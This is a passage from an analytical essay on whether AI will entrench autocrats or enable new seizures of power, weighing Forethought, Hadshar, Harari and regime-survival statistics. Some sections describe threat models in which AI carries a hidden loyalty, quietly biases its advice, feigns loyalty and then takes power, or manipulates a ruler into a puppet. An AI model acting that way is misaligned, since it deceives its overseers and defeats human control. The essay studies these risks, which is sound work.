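Filan raised a different objection to the last step, which was that an executive who has just proved that AI can conceal a loyalty should suspect his own AI of concealing one from him. Davidson replied that a company could have much better tests than any outsider, and that an AI trained to pass the outsiders' tests might still fail one it had never encountered. But he granted that a plotter would probably have to deploy his systems in the army faster than his rivals, and that an executive worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to do so.

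If each of the six steps had a 60% chance of happening once the previous ones had, an invented figure, the whole story would have a chance of just under 5%. But the argument doesn't depend on this story, because a president could reach the same result in three steps. The army would have to automate, the robots obey him, and he ignore the courts and the legislature. At 60% a step, that comes to about 22%. He also wouldn't need a hidden loyalty or a brilliant AI strategist, because he could demand obedience openly as commander-in-chief.

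### Power that nobody openly seizes

Hadshar later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration, and in an interview with the organisation she described how her views differ from Davidson's. Both worry about power grabs, but she gives more weight than he does to economic forces and to what she calls epistemic interference, a loss of people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. She is most worried about combinations of the three. Wealth buys political influence, influence helps a company control what people learn, and people who don't know what is happening can't organise against it.

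The profile illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the compute used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would bring economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal fails. All of the council's AI quietly favours Apex, but less advanced systems can't detect the bias. By 2035 Apex's executives and their partners could take over the council outright, but they see no need to.

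This is still a seizure of power by the broad definition, because people who lacked unchecked control end up with it. It would be harder to resist than a coup, because there would be no illegal order for an officer to refuse and no obvious moment for protest.

Hadshar's economic argument includes the mechanism of *The Intelligence Curse*, in which governments stop depending on their citizens' work. She suggests that Norway may have stayed democratic despite its oil because its government still needed taxpayers. By her recollection, oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If nearly all revenue eventually came from AI, as she expects, no democracy, however established, would have that protection. She also mentions a company or country growing until it accounts for 99% of world production, though she says this would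 need a very large intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems improve AI systems.

The argument about public understanding is the least developed. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, cited research co-authored by Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than many had feared. Hadshar agreed that AI might improve public knowledge, since it will also make fact-checking easier. But she expects people to rely increasingly on AI assistants to choose and summarise what they read, and a company could bias an assistant in ways its users would struggle to notice. Qureshi objected that few people would trust ChatGPT's account of OpenAI. Hadshar replied that journalists and judges matter more as checks than the general public, and that they may have to use AI to keep up with the volume of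 information. She describes how the harm could happen but doesn't claim that it will.

### How demanding the premises are

Nearly all these routes require AI that can replace people in most of the relevant work, and several require AI much more capable than the best human experts. Their other requirements differ.

| Route to power | Does the army have to automate first? | Does one developer need a large lead? |
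|---|---|---|
| A head of state whom military AI openly obeys | Yes | No |
| An executive whose AI is secretly loyal to him | Yes | Probably, to escape detection |
| A group that hacks military AI | Yes | Yes, in hacking |
| A private army built in secret | No | Yes, a very large one |
| An elected leader who removes checks step by step | No | No, though sole access to the best AI would help him |
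| Concentration through wealth and control of information | No | No, if a few firms together control most advanced AI |

Slow progress would therefore rule out some seizures but not others. Hadshar thinks the private robot army depends entirely on an intelligence explosion. She thinks that even with slower progress, a president could still demand loyal military AI from several evenly matched suppliers if they failed to coordinate to refuse him.

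AI is closer to some of the required skills than to others. Davidson said in 2025 that research on persuasion had surprised him. University of Zurich researchers had AI systems post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. As he remembered it, the AI did about as well as the most persuasive human commenters. Filan added that the researchers would probably never publish the study, because the forum forbids AI systems from posing as people. Davidson expected skill at political strategy to arrive later. AI can learn coding quickly because developers can check at once whether a program runs, but it takes much longer to find out whether a political plan worked.

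More recent evidence, from Anthropic's 2026 findings on military and intelligence tasks and the case of the lone consultant in Mali, supports the idea that a few people can do work that once took many more. Neither shows that AI can run a coup, and the consultant was serving a government that already held power.

In hacking and AI research, a system's ability only partly determines how much it would help someone seize power. A model that can break into military networks is much less useful to a plotter if the defenders have had it for six months and used it to repair the flaws. Automated AI research helps an executive plant a secret loyalty in a model only if his human colleagues no longer see what the systems are doing. The most important evidence is therefore about who has access and who is watching, which capability tests don't measure.

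### Rival developers, cautious armies and detection

Davidson accepts much of the objection that several equally capable companies could keep one another in check. Two companies that trained their models separately could audit each other's for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's AI control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. These measures would greatly reduce the danger from a single company executive, but they would do less against a president who required every supplier to deliver obedient systems. His opponents might have AI just as good as his, but they couldn't install it on robots that the government owns.

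Armies are also slow to adopt new technology. Qureshi pointed out that military procurement takes years and that existing suppliers defend their contracts. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took about four or five years under the pressure of war. The comparison is weak, because inventing a bomb is a different task from replacing soldiers throughout an army. She made a better point when she said that an army that adopts little AI for years gets no practice in vetting it, and may then have to buy a great deal of it in a crisis.

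She also notes that a coup may need only a small automated force. Coups in general can succeed with a small force, but relying on one creates a difficulty for the argument. If only a small share of an army is automated, many human soldiers remain, and plotters would again have to win them over or deceive them. Established democracies have been good at resisting that kind of coup, so AI would have to help mainly by spreading the false belief that the coup had already succeeded.

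The strongest objection to the idea that a company could seize power is that it would be caught. Forethought replies that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, and may not get to see its training data or code. But Davidson also gives reasons to doubt that a company could keep its plan secret. If it trained a model with a secret loyalty and somebody kept a copy, a new test five years later could expose the plan. He finds it hard to predict how easily outsiders could detect such a loyalty, and thinks an executive might see a risk of being caught for most of an intelligence explosion. The objection is weaker against a president who openly builds a loyal army, because there is no comparable secret to keep.

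Hadshar doubts that people would recognise a seizure in time to stop it together, even though almost everyone would lose if it succeeded, including most people who are powerful now. War, unemployment and arguments over the rights of AI systems could distract them, and backroom deals between companies and officials might look like ordinary corruption. Rich people might also be content to give up political rights they rarely think about in exchange for more wealth.

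Forethought is more hopeful about preparing in advance. It wants developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help plant secret loyalties, armies to buy from several suppliers, and legislators from all the main parties to know what the leading models can do. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but Forethought argues that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came along, so modest barriers could prevent most attempts. It has no data on how many would-be dictators are opportunists, though Reeves's story fits, since he acts on an opening his job gave him.

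Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He based it on two uncertain steps at roughly 40% each, which would give 16%, and added that the true number might be higher because a president and a company are separate sources of risk. He was more pessimistic about existing autocracies such as China and Russia, which he put at "very large risk" because their rulers have already completed at least half of the process. He said AI might entrench the present system there. He doesn't claim that a new dictatorship is more likely than an entrenched old one. He considers the American case the most important mainly because a dictator there might be able to dominate the rest of the world.

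## The case that AI makes autocrats less secure

A third position holds that AI could shorten an autocrat's rule, either because someone captures the systems he depends on or because those systems mislead him. Davidson claims that the rulers of China and Russia are already halfway to an AI-backed dictatorship, but this assumes that the AI would serve them. It might instead serve a security chief or a foreign supplier.

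AI could make an autocrat less secure without weakening autocracy. If a general used AI to overthrow a dictator and then ruled in his place, that would be a new seizure of power, and the population would be no freer.

### One person to manipulate

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the best-known version of the argument in *Nexus* (2024). Like Svolik, he thinks dictators have most to fear from their subordinates. In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier, but that their subordinates could always overthrow them or turn them into puppets. A ruler who hands much of his government to AI puts it in the position those subordinates held. He also loses his usual means of discipline because, as SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, explains, AI systems don't respond to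 fear or punishment.

Harari argues that even if an AI learned to manipulate an American president, it might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, while in a highly centralised state it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". In *Nexus* he writes that dictators are likely to be the "weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

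A ruler might use AI to read intercepted messages and rank his officers by how likely they are to betray him. If he dismisses the officers it ranks worst, he never learns whether they were plotting. After several years, every remaining commander is someone the system rated as loyal, so whoever can influence the ratings has in effect chosen the high command. That could be the head of the security service, an engineer who adjusts the software or a foreign intelligence agency that has hacked it. In Harari's version, it is the AI itself. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of his book *Nexus*, presents this as an alignment problem, meaning the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its owner intends. A surveillance system powerful enough to create a totalitarian state could also act against the autocrat.

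People could capture a ruler this way without any great advance in AI, as long as he relies on the ratings. Harari has said that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. A paranoid ruler may be slow to develop that trust. He could also buy systems from two makers and compare their answers, though systems trained on the same police files would share many mistakes.

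Harari's scenario, in which an AI manipulates a dictator, is a much greater danger to established autocrats, whom no ally can check, than to other dictators. In Svolik's account, established autocrats are rare and most dictators govern with allies who can still threaten them. Generals with their own information could therefore object if an AI manipulated the ruler.

Harari's comparison with democracies is weaker, because governors and judges protect a country only if they act. He also thinks AI could damage democracy in another way. He describes democracy as a conversation that would collapse if bots supplied most of the voices. His argument shows at most that an autocracy is easier to capture from the top, and leaves open whether democracies are safer overall.

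He has also argued that AI could strengthen dictatorships. In a 2018 article quoted by Democracy Digest, he wrote that democracies outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they processed information better, and that AI might change that. He still accepts that AI could make a Soviet-style state more efficient than a decentralised one by analysing the information that overwhelmed Soviet officials. These views are compatible, because AI could make an autocracy better run while making its ruler easier to control.

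### Guards strong enough to remove the ruler

Every dictator faces the *guardianship dilemma*. He needs armed forces strong enough to defeat a mass uprising, but forces that strong can also overthrow him. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* summarises the standard view, which is that rulers concentrate on preventing coups unless they expect a strong threat from outside the regime, in which case they concentrate on military competence. Ben Ali kept his army small and poorly equipped as a precaution against coups. Paine adds that disloyal soldiers can either stage a coup or decline to defend the ruler against a crowd, as the Romanian army did in 1989.

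AI guards that obeyed only the ruler could solve the dilemma. They would neither plot against him nor sympathise with protesters, so he could safely make them as strong as he liked. But few rulers can write or inspect the software, so the engineers who build and maintain the robots would gain much of the power that soldiers have over him.

If an autocrat relies on robot soldiers, an engineer could betray him more easily than a human soldier could. A soldier who plots a coup has to recruit other soldiers, any of whom may report the plot, but one engineer who secretly altered the robots' software could turn them all against the autocrat at once.

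Rulers also have less control over engineers who live abroad. China's leaders could arrest a disloyal Chinese engineer, but the ruler of Belarus or Equatorial Guinea would probably buy his robots from a foreign supplier. Although the supplier would be unlikely to want to govern the country, it could disable the robots during an uprising, perhaps on its own government's orders, with the same effect as an army standing aside.

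The safeguards that Forethought proposes for military AI would bring the dilemma back. It suggests off-switches under human control, a rule that several people must approve orders to large groups of weapons, and more than one supplier. These measures would help protect an autocrat against robots with hidden loyalties, but an officer who could shut down mutinous robots could also do so during a revolution. A ruler who rejected off-switches would have to trust the robots' builders completely.

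Partial automation would reduce an autocrat's dependence on loyal forces without removing it. A reader commenting on the academic Roff's blog post about autonomous weapons imagined riot-control robots that still needed remote human operators. The regime would need a smaller loyal force and could use digital records to supervise the operators closely, but they could still refuse to fire.

### Coups against the incumbent

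Forethought says its account of AI-enabled coups applies to autocracies as well as democracies. Only its analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies, and it thinks many of the safeguard principles apply more widely. In an autocracy the head of state already rules, so the threat to him comes from his own officers and AI developers.

Forethought describes one route to power in which a senior officer abuses military procurement to build a personal guard and later uses it to take over. Hacking the army's automated weapons would work as well against a dictator as against an elected government.

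Some features of autocracy would make these coups easier. Forethought recommends sharing the best AI with legislators, auditors and other independent parties so that no one has exclusive access. An autocrat has good reason to refuse, since he would be giving powerful tools to people who might replace him. He could reserve the best systems for himself, but he would then depend on his technical staff to tell him whether anyone else had access.

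The incumbent also has advantages, since he can demand the best systems before anyone else gets them and arrest people on suspicion alone. A country that only imports AI has no frontier developer who could build a hidden loyalty into its army's AI, so the danger comes from security officials and foreign suppliers. Forethought doesn't estimate how likely AI-enabled coups are, and Davidson's "very made up" 10% estimate was only for the United States. The argument shows that an autocrat could be the victim of such a coup, but not that AI would make him less safe overall.

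A coup against one autocrat could leave the population with a more durable dictatorship. Forethought points out that a successful plotter could replace even his closest human allies with AI. He would then be free of the people who most often remove dictators. If the plotter's AI only pretended to be loyal, it could help him win and then take power itself.

### Rulers who misread their own countries

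An autocrat can also lose power through his own mistakes. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that machine learning will make those mistakes worse. They describe politics as a feedback loop in which a government acts and then learns the results. Democracies get feedback from elections, the press and opposition parties, though it is often poor. Autocrats suppress these sources and have to rely on informers, petitions and statistics. Machine learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, seems to offer them a way to learn what people think without letting them speak freely or vote.

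The data an autocracy uses to train AI reflect the regime's own beliefs. Suppose the police train a model on past arrests to identify likely dissidents. If they have mostly arrested members of one minority, the model will flag that minority, the police will arrest more of its members, and the model will then be trained on those arrests too. The same loop can occur in a democracy, but there people can protest publicly, and officials may learn that the system is wrong. In an autocracy few people dare to complain and officials often share the prejudice, so the ruler mistakes his own assumptions for evidence.

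Censorship also destroys information. Farrell and colleagues mention research from 2013 suggesting that Chinese censors removed online criticism more slowly than outsiders expected because the leadership learned useful things from it. Software that found and deleted every complaint would leave leaders with less of this information.

The essay's Chinese examples show how easily officials in an autocracy can mislead its leaders. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built an online system for reporting diseases. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials didn't use the system, punished doctors who raised the alarm, and, until a political meeting ended, insisted that there were no new cases. In the campaign against rural poverty, some officials improved their figures by pushing villagers into crowded city apartments, where some became poor again.

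But people, not machine learning, caused these failures. The reporting system in Wuhan might have helped if officials had used it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* uses a mathematical model of dictatorship to show that a ruler can become badly misinformed without any AI. In the model, repression makes the dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely.

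AI could make some of the information that reaches autocrats more accurate. Hospital or electricity records sent automatically to the capital would be harder for a provincial official to falsify than a written report. This would help most with facts that don't depend on what frightened people are willing to write. Even then, officials would choose what to measure and how to present the results, and most of them would know what the ruler wanted to hear.

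The essay appeared before the wide use of AI chatbots, which might mislead a ruler more directly. The United Nations University describes Stanford research in which people who talked to a flattering chatbot became more self-centred and morally dogmatic, yet rated it as no less objective than one that didn't flatter them. The Decoder reports on a mathematical model in which a chatbot could draw even an ideally rational user into a spiral of false belief, but the model is highly simplified and nobody knows how often this happens in practice. Neither piece of research involved rulers, who already have plenty of human flatterers, and a chatbot that flattered a dictator a little might still be more candid than his ministers.

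A badly misinformed regime can survive for a long time. China's Communist Party stayed in power after the famine of 1959 to 1961, which Farrell and colleagues say killed more than 30 million people and attribute partly to Beijing's ignorance of what was happening. The researchers expect regimes that rely on distorted data to become unstable eventually, but their evidence better supports the claim that AI could lead dictators to make terrible decisions than the claim that it would bring them down.

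### Weaker at first, then stronger

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in *Can democracy survive AI?* (Nepali Times) that AI's effect on autocracies could reverse over time. The article updates his "J-curve", a graph of countries' stability against their openness. Closed autocracies are fairly stable because they are closed, and mature democracies are stable because they are open. The curve dips in the middle because countries between the two are the most likely to break down under stress.

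Bremmer argues that technology changes the shape of the J curve. The early internet helped citizens and open societies, but later technologies concentrated data in the hands of governments and large companies. He expects the spread of AI to flatten the J into a shallow U, making both tightly closed and very open societies more fragile. Later, once a few organisations control much better models, AI could strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies, so that the curve favours closed systems. He thinks decentralised, open-source AI could prevent this, citing engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building a public model on top of one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

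He doesn't explain why closed regimes would become fragile first. One possible reason, based on the distorted-data argument, is that rulers could adopt flawed tools before better ones were available. The essay also gives no dates, which makes the forecast hard to test, because an autocracy's fall would fit the first phase and its survival would fit the second.

AI could make autocracies less secure at first and still entrench those that survive. As a hypothetical example, suppose a regime that normally has a 5% chance of ending each year faces an 8% chance for the first ten years of AI and a 1% chance for the next forty. It would have about a 29% chance of lasting all fifty years, compared with 8% if the risk had stayed at 5%.

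### Present systems and much stronger ones

The arguments that AI endangers autocrats depend on very different levels of technology.

| Danger to the ruler | AI it requires | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted data lead him into bad decisions | Machine learning already in use | He trusts the results and nobody dares to correct them |
| A chatbot reinforces his false beliefs | Present chatbots | He relies on it more than on people who disagree |
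| An official or engineer manipulates the surveillance system that he uses to judge his generals | Present software could be enough | He acts on its reports without checking them |
| A supplier or engineer turns his automated guards against him or disables them | Autonomous forces able to replace most soldiers | He gives up most of his human guards |
| An AI makes him its puppet | Much stronger AI with goals of its own and great skill at deception | He trusts it with major decisions |

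Forethought's scenarios require stronger AI systems than those available today. Bremmer's first phase could begin with present technology, but his second depends on AI improving further and on a few organisations controlling the best models.

Bad information could therefore endanger rulers while they still depend on human soldiers, whereas automated guards would endanger them only once the technology could replace those soldiers. A cautious autocrat could avoid the danger from automated guards by automating surveillance and keeping a human army, but that army could still refuse to defend him.

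## How often autocracies and democracies fall, and what AI would have to change

AI can lengthen or shorten a ruler's time in power only by changing the risks he already faces. Political scientists have measured those risks for most countries since 1946. We can use their figures to work out how strong AI's effect would have to be for newly entrenched autocracies to outnumber new seizures of power, or the reverse.

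### How long autocratic regimes last

Insiders carried out about two-thirds of the unconstitutional removals of dictators that Svolik recorded between 1946 and 2008. About a third of all dictators left office without being removed unconstitutionally, so insiders brought down a little under half of the total. But a regime often outlives its dictator. After Islamist militants assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over, and that circle went on ruling by the same rules.

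Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, count regimes instead of rulers. They define a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. A general who ousts a fellow member of his junta changes only the leader, but a new regime begins if officers from a rival ethnic group oust the junta in a country where ethnicity drives politics.

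Geddes and her colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. These regimes ruled for a combined 4,587 years. In 2010, 54 were still in power and 226 had ended, a rate of 4.9% a year. The median regime lasted 14 years, about what a steady yearly risk of 4.9% would produce. The risk varied greatly with who held power.

| Who rules | Yearly chance that the regime ends | What followed its fall |
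|---|---|---|
| The officer corps, which can restrain the leader (military) | About 13% | Democracy, more often than not |
| One man whom neither a party nor the army can restrain (personalist) | Close to his own yearly risk of removal | Mostly a new autocracy, but since 1990 democracy about half the time |
| A ruling party (dominant-party) | Below the military rate | Mostly a new autocracy, but since 1990 democracy about two times in three |
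| A royal family (monarchy) | About 2% | Democracy in one country of eight (Nepal) |

The figures for monarchies come from very few cases, with only seven still in power in 2010.

Leaders lasted seven years on average and fell about twice as often as regimes. A monarch's yearly risk of removal was about 5%, compared with 2% for the monarchy, since relatives who push a king aside usually keep the throne in the family. In personalist regimes the two rates were similar, because little of the regime remains once the ruler is gone. AI that kept the generals from overthrowing a personalist ruler would probably prolong his regime as well, while in a monarchy it would mostly determine which member of the family rules.

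More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy. In 1979, for example, Iran went from the Shah's monarchy to a clerical government with no democratic interval. Unbroken stretches of undemocratic rule therefore lasted longer than single regimes, with a median of 23 or 28 years depending on the dataset.

Fewer than one in five autocracies that fell by force, whether to a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion, gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between the countries, so force may not be the cause of the gap.

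After losing power, 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death. Leaders of party regimes escaped all three 80% of the time if the country democratised, but only 36% of the time if a new autocracy replaced them. Some autocrats have therefore had a selfish reason to accept an election before their rivals overthrew them. If AI made an overthrow unlikely, that reason would weaken, and fewer regimes would end through elections, the route that most often leads to democracy.

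### Coups since 1950

Powell and Thyne's list has 491 coup attempts between 1950 and 2024, of which 245 succeeded, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Plotters made an attempt in about 4% of country-years. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. It covers only a few more years, so it must also count many events that Powell and Thyne leave out. In both lists, about half of attempted coups succeeded.

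Coups became rarer, then more frequent again. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted almost three dozen in the decade to 2010. According to Noon Post, which cites their data, only about one coup a year succeeded in the decade before 2021, but in 2021 four succeeded in Africa and one in Myanmar. It counts at least ten successful and seven failed attempts in Africa since 2020. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa (18)* records that an elite army unit in Madagascar removed President Andry Rajoelina in October 2025. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warn that substantial revisions to their list are coming.

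The new wave of coups is weak evidence about whether AI will entrench autocrats or help others seize power, because soldiers overthrow dictators as well as elected presidents. It does show that coups still threaten rulers in poor countries, even though surveillance equipment is already widely on sale.

### How often democracies break down

The number of democratic breakdowns depends heavily on the definition of democracy. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) compared several datasets for 2000 to 2018. He also built a statistical model from earlier history, using only a country's income and state capacity, to see how many breakdowns it would have predicted.

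| Dataset | What it treats as a democracy | Breakdowns, 2000–2018 | Breakdowns the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | A score of 6 or more on a scale from −10 to 10 | 22 | 22 |
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | Competitive elections in which nearly all adults may vote | 31 | 30 |
| V-Dem | Sufficiently free and fair elections, by expert rating | 40 | 19 |

Polity and V-Dem each counted roughly 90 democracies in a typical year of this period, so democracies failed at about 1.3% a year by Polity's standard and 2.3% by V-Dem's. Treisman concludes that breakdowns were no more common than expected, given that many poor countries with weak states became democracies in the 1990s. His conclusion fits the first two rows of the table well, but V-Dem's count of breakdowns was double the prediction, and the model matched it only after he added growth rates and each country's democratic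 history.

Treisman also reports that, by V-Dem's ratings, 15 democracies became autocracies between 2000 and 2020. That is far fewer than the 40 breakdowns, which suggests that many countries recovered. Losing 15 of about 90 democracies in twenty years is a rate of 0.9% a year.

Elected leaders now end more democracies than coups do. Freedom House, an American organisation, has rated countries' liberties since 1972. Incumbents were responsible for 76% of the cases in which a country lost its top rating, "free", and coups for 23%. In Polity's data, which go back to the early 1800s, the shares are 49% and 44%. Treisman attributes the shift to a sharp fall in coups, since incumbents have not been subverting democracies at a historically unusual rate.

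Most failures happened in young, poor democracies. By Polity's standard, 73% were in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had an income below $10,000 a person. Excluding foreign occupations, no democracy in Treisman's data had failed with an income above about $26,000 a person or after more than 52 years of democracy.

The newest V-Dem figures are worse than those he used. Nord and colleagues find eight fewer democracies than at the peak in 2016. They also count 44 countries becoming more autocratic, though some of these were already autocracies. That is six fewer than in 2021, but the drop doesn't necessarily mean an improvement, because a country leaves the group once its new regime has settled, as Russia and Türkiye did.

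### A worked example

The chance that a regime survives T years is S = (1 − h)^T, where h is the breakdown rate, the yearly chance that the regime ends. The formula assumes that h stays the same every year. The first set of numbers is illustrative.

If 90 autocracies, about as many as exist now, had an annual breakdown rate of 4%, S over 50 years would be 0.96^50, or 13%, and about 12 of them would survive without a break. If AI cut the rate to 1%, S would rise to 61% and about 54 would survive. AI would then have entrenched about 43 more regimes (the difference between the unrounded figures).

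If 90 democracies each have a 0.5% chance of failing per year, about 20 will have failed after 50 years. For AI to add the same 43 cases, 63 would have to fail, which requires a rate of about 2.4% a year, almost five times the original. On these numbers, entrenching autocracies looks like a much easier way for AI to add many cases than making more democracies fail.

At the historical failure rate of 4.9% a year, only about 7 of the example's 90 autocracies would last 50 years, so cutting the rate to 1% would add 47. Democracies also fail more often than the example assumed. At Polity's rate of 1.3%, about 47 of the 90 democracies would last 50 years without a break, and practically all of those would also have to fail to match the 47 extra autocracies. At V-Dem's 2.3%, only 28 would last, so even if all of them failed, the loss would be smaller than the gain in autocracies.

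This result seems to favour entrenchment largely because it assumes that AI cuts the autocrats' risk to a fifth. A fairer test applies the same factor to both sides.

| AI's effect on the yearly rates | Extra autocracies that last 50 years | Extra democracies that fail, from Polity's 1.3% | Extra democracies that fail, from V-Dem's 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the autocratic rate, doubles the democratic one | 19 | 23 | 20 |
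| Quarters the autocratic rate, quadruples the democratic one | 41 | 41 | 27 |

If AI cuts autocracies' risk of falling by the same factor as it raises democracies' risk, entrenchment and new seizures produce similar numbers of cases. Entrenchment produces more only if the effect is large and V-Dem's stricter standard is used, because few unbroken democracies are then left to fall. History alone therefore doesn't make entrenchment the more likely outcome. That conclusion also requires an argument that AI will reduce autocrats' risks more than it raises democracies'.

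### How large an effect is plausible

Cutting the rate at which autocracies fall from 4.9% to 1% would take more than good surveillance of the ruling coalition. If regimes fell to insiders as often as Svolik's dictators did, AI that stopped every insider plot would leave a rate of about 2.7%. This assumption is generous, since insiders often replace the dictator but keep the regime. To reach 1%, AI would also have to prevent more than 60% of the remaining failures from uprisings, foreign intervention and other causes.

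But differences this large already exist without AI. Military regimes ended at more than six times the rate of monarchies. Part of that gap may be survivorship bias, because the monarchies that lasted into the later decades were probably the hardest to overthrow. Even so, an army divides power among its officers while a royal family keeps it to itself, so the two kinds of regime differ in how many armed people the ruler has to satisfy, and AI might change that number.

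AI would have to work differently to bring down different democracies. A young democracy with a weak state already runs a substantial risk of falling, usually to its own elected leader. AI that made it easier to enforce laws selectively or replace obstructive officials would add to this common danger. An automated army would instead bring back the threat of coups, which now end democracies much less often than they once did.

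Rich, long-established democracies have almost never fallen. Whether that record is a good guide to what could happen with AI depends on why wealth has protected them. Treisman cites the argument that people in developed countries are educated, well connected and technically skilled, so they can watch their leaders and resist them. If that is the reason, AI could weaken the protection by making citizens easier to control, even while the country grew richer. If AI revenue also freed governments from relying on taxpayers, as oil revenue can, a high income would no longer be a sign that a democracy was safe.

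### What a simple count of countries leaves out

Counts of regime changes give every country equal weight, whatever its population. By V-Dem's ratings, 19 autocracies became democracies between 2000 and 2020, and 15 democracies became autocracies. But Treisman notes that almost two billion people lived in the new autocracies, most of them in India, and only 370 million in the new democracies.

A single average rate also understates how many autocracies would survive. If 45 regimes had a monarchy's 2% annual risk of falling and 45 had a military regime's 13%, the average would be 7.5%. If all 90 ran that average risk, about 2 would last 50 years. With the separate rates, about 16 would, nearly all from the safer group. Some autocracies will therefore last half a century with or without AI, so their survival shouldn't count as evidence of its effect.

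Regimes can also change more than once, but the formula counts a democracy as lost after its first breakdown, even if it later recovers, and an autocracy as ended even if another dictator takes over. A better calculation would let countries move both ways. If each autocracy has a yearly chance d of becoming a democracy, and each democracy a yearly chance b of becoming an autocracy, then democracies make up d ÷ (d + b) of all countries in the long run. A median undemocratic spell of 28 years implies a d of about 2.4%. With Polity's 1.3% for b, the long-run share of democracies is 65%.

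If AI halved d by helping autocrats to hold on, the share would eventually fall to 48%. It would fall to the same level if AI instead doubled b by helping people to seize power, because the long-run share depends only on the ratio between the two rates. But the world would approach that share about twice as fast if AI doubled b. Entrenchment matters even to someone who worries only about seizures, because a democracy that falls can recover only if autocracies still end.

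The past rates may not hold either. Geddes and her colleagues' data stop in 2010 and come mostly from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each supported friendly dictatorships and military regimes were common. Personalist regimes have since become a larger share of autocracies. Geddes and her colleagues also define autocracy more narrowly than V-Dem does. They counted 54 dictatorships in 2010, while V-Dem's total has not fallen below 82 since 2000, partly because it includes small countries. Applying a 4.9% rate to today's 92 autocracies therefore gives a rough estimate.

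Finally, counts of breakdowns give a seizure in a powerful state the same weight as any other. Treisman's estimate from Polity data implies about a 2% chance of democratic breakdown in the United States over 50 years. If AI made the annual risk ten times as high, the 50-year chance would be 18%. In a table of 90 democracies, this would add about 0.16 to the expected number of breakdowns, which rounding would erase, although a breakdown in the United States could do more harm than many others combined.

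### Forecasts

The most detailed estimate for either outcome is for the United States. Treisman used each country's income, growth, democratic history and neighbours to predict its risk of breakdown. In the latest year of each dataset, the estimated yearly risk for the United States was 0.04% by Polity's standard and 0.07% by V-Dem's. The chance of losing Freedom House's "free" status, a less drastic change, was 0.6%. By Polity's standard, Germany's estimated risk in 1932 was 115 times the American risk in 2018. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the risk to Chile's level in 1972, the year before its coup. Treisman still calls an American breakdown extremely unlikely in the published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023).

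These models have a fair record over short periods. Treisman fitted them to data up to 2017 and ranked countries by risk. His top 20 included four of the seven electoral democracies that V-Dem recorded as failing in 2019 and 2020. A machine-learning model with about 450 variables had picked three of the seven. But a model that ranks countries well for two years may miss a change in the whole process by which democracies fail, and none of the variables concerns AI.

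Events have already cast some doubt on the low estimate for the United States. Treisman also modelled the chance that the country would drop out of V-Dem's class of liberal democracies and found it very low, but Nord and colleagues report that it did so in 2025. They write that only six countries have had a larger one-year fall on their index since 2000, five after military coups and one, Tunisia, after a self-coup. American elections have so far held up, so democracy there has not broken down in the sense used here. Polity had already classed the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, a decision Treisman thinks inconsistent with Polity's own rules. In a later interview, ECPS's *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, he sees many parallels between Trump's tactics and those of modern autocrats who rule by controlling information.

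Davidson's rough 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States is much higher than these models imply. Spread over 30 years, it would mean a yearly risk of about 0.35%, nearly nine times Treisman's estimate from Polity's data. Both can be right only if AI changes the conditions that produced the past record, as Davidson expects. Treisman's estimate doesn't account for AI and Davidson's isn't based on historical data, so neither can confirm the other.

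There seems to be no published numerical forecast of entrenchment. Davidson and Amodei both warn of it in China without giving a probability. Such a forecast could be tested sooner than its long horizon suggests. One regime surviving ten years is weak evidence, since it has a 60% chance of doing so at the historical rate of 4.9% a year. But across 90 regimes, about 54 would survive a decade at that rate and about 81 at 1% a year, a difference large enough to notice by the late 2030s.

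## What surveillance and AI have done for autocrats so far

If AI is going to make autocracies fall less often, the surveillance systems that rulers have bought since about 2000 should already show some effect. Researchers have found effects on protests and arrests, but no reliable effect on whether regimes survive. Most of the tools they studied used little or no AI.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

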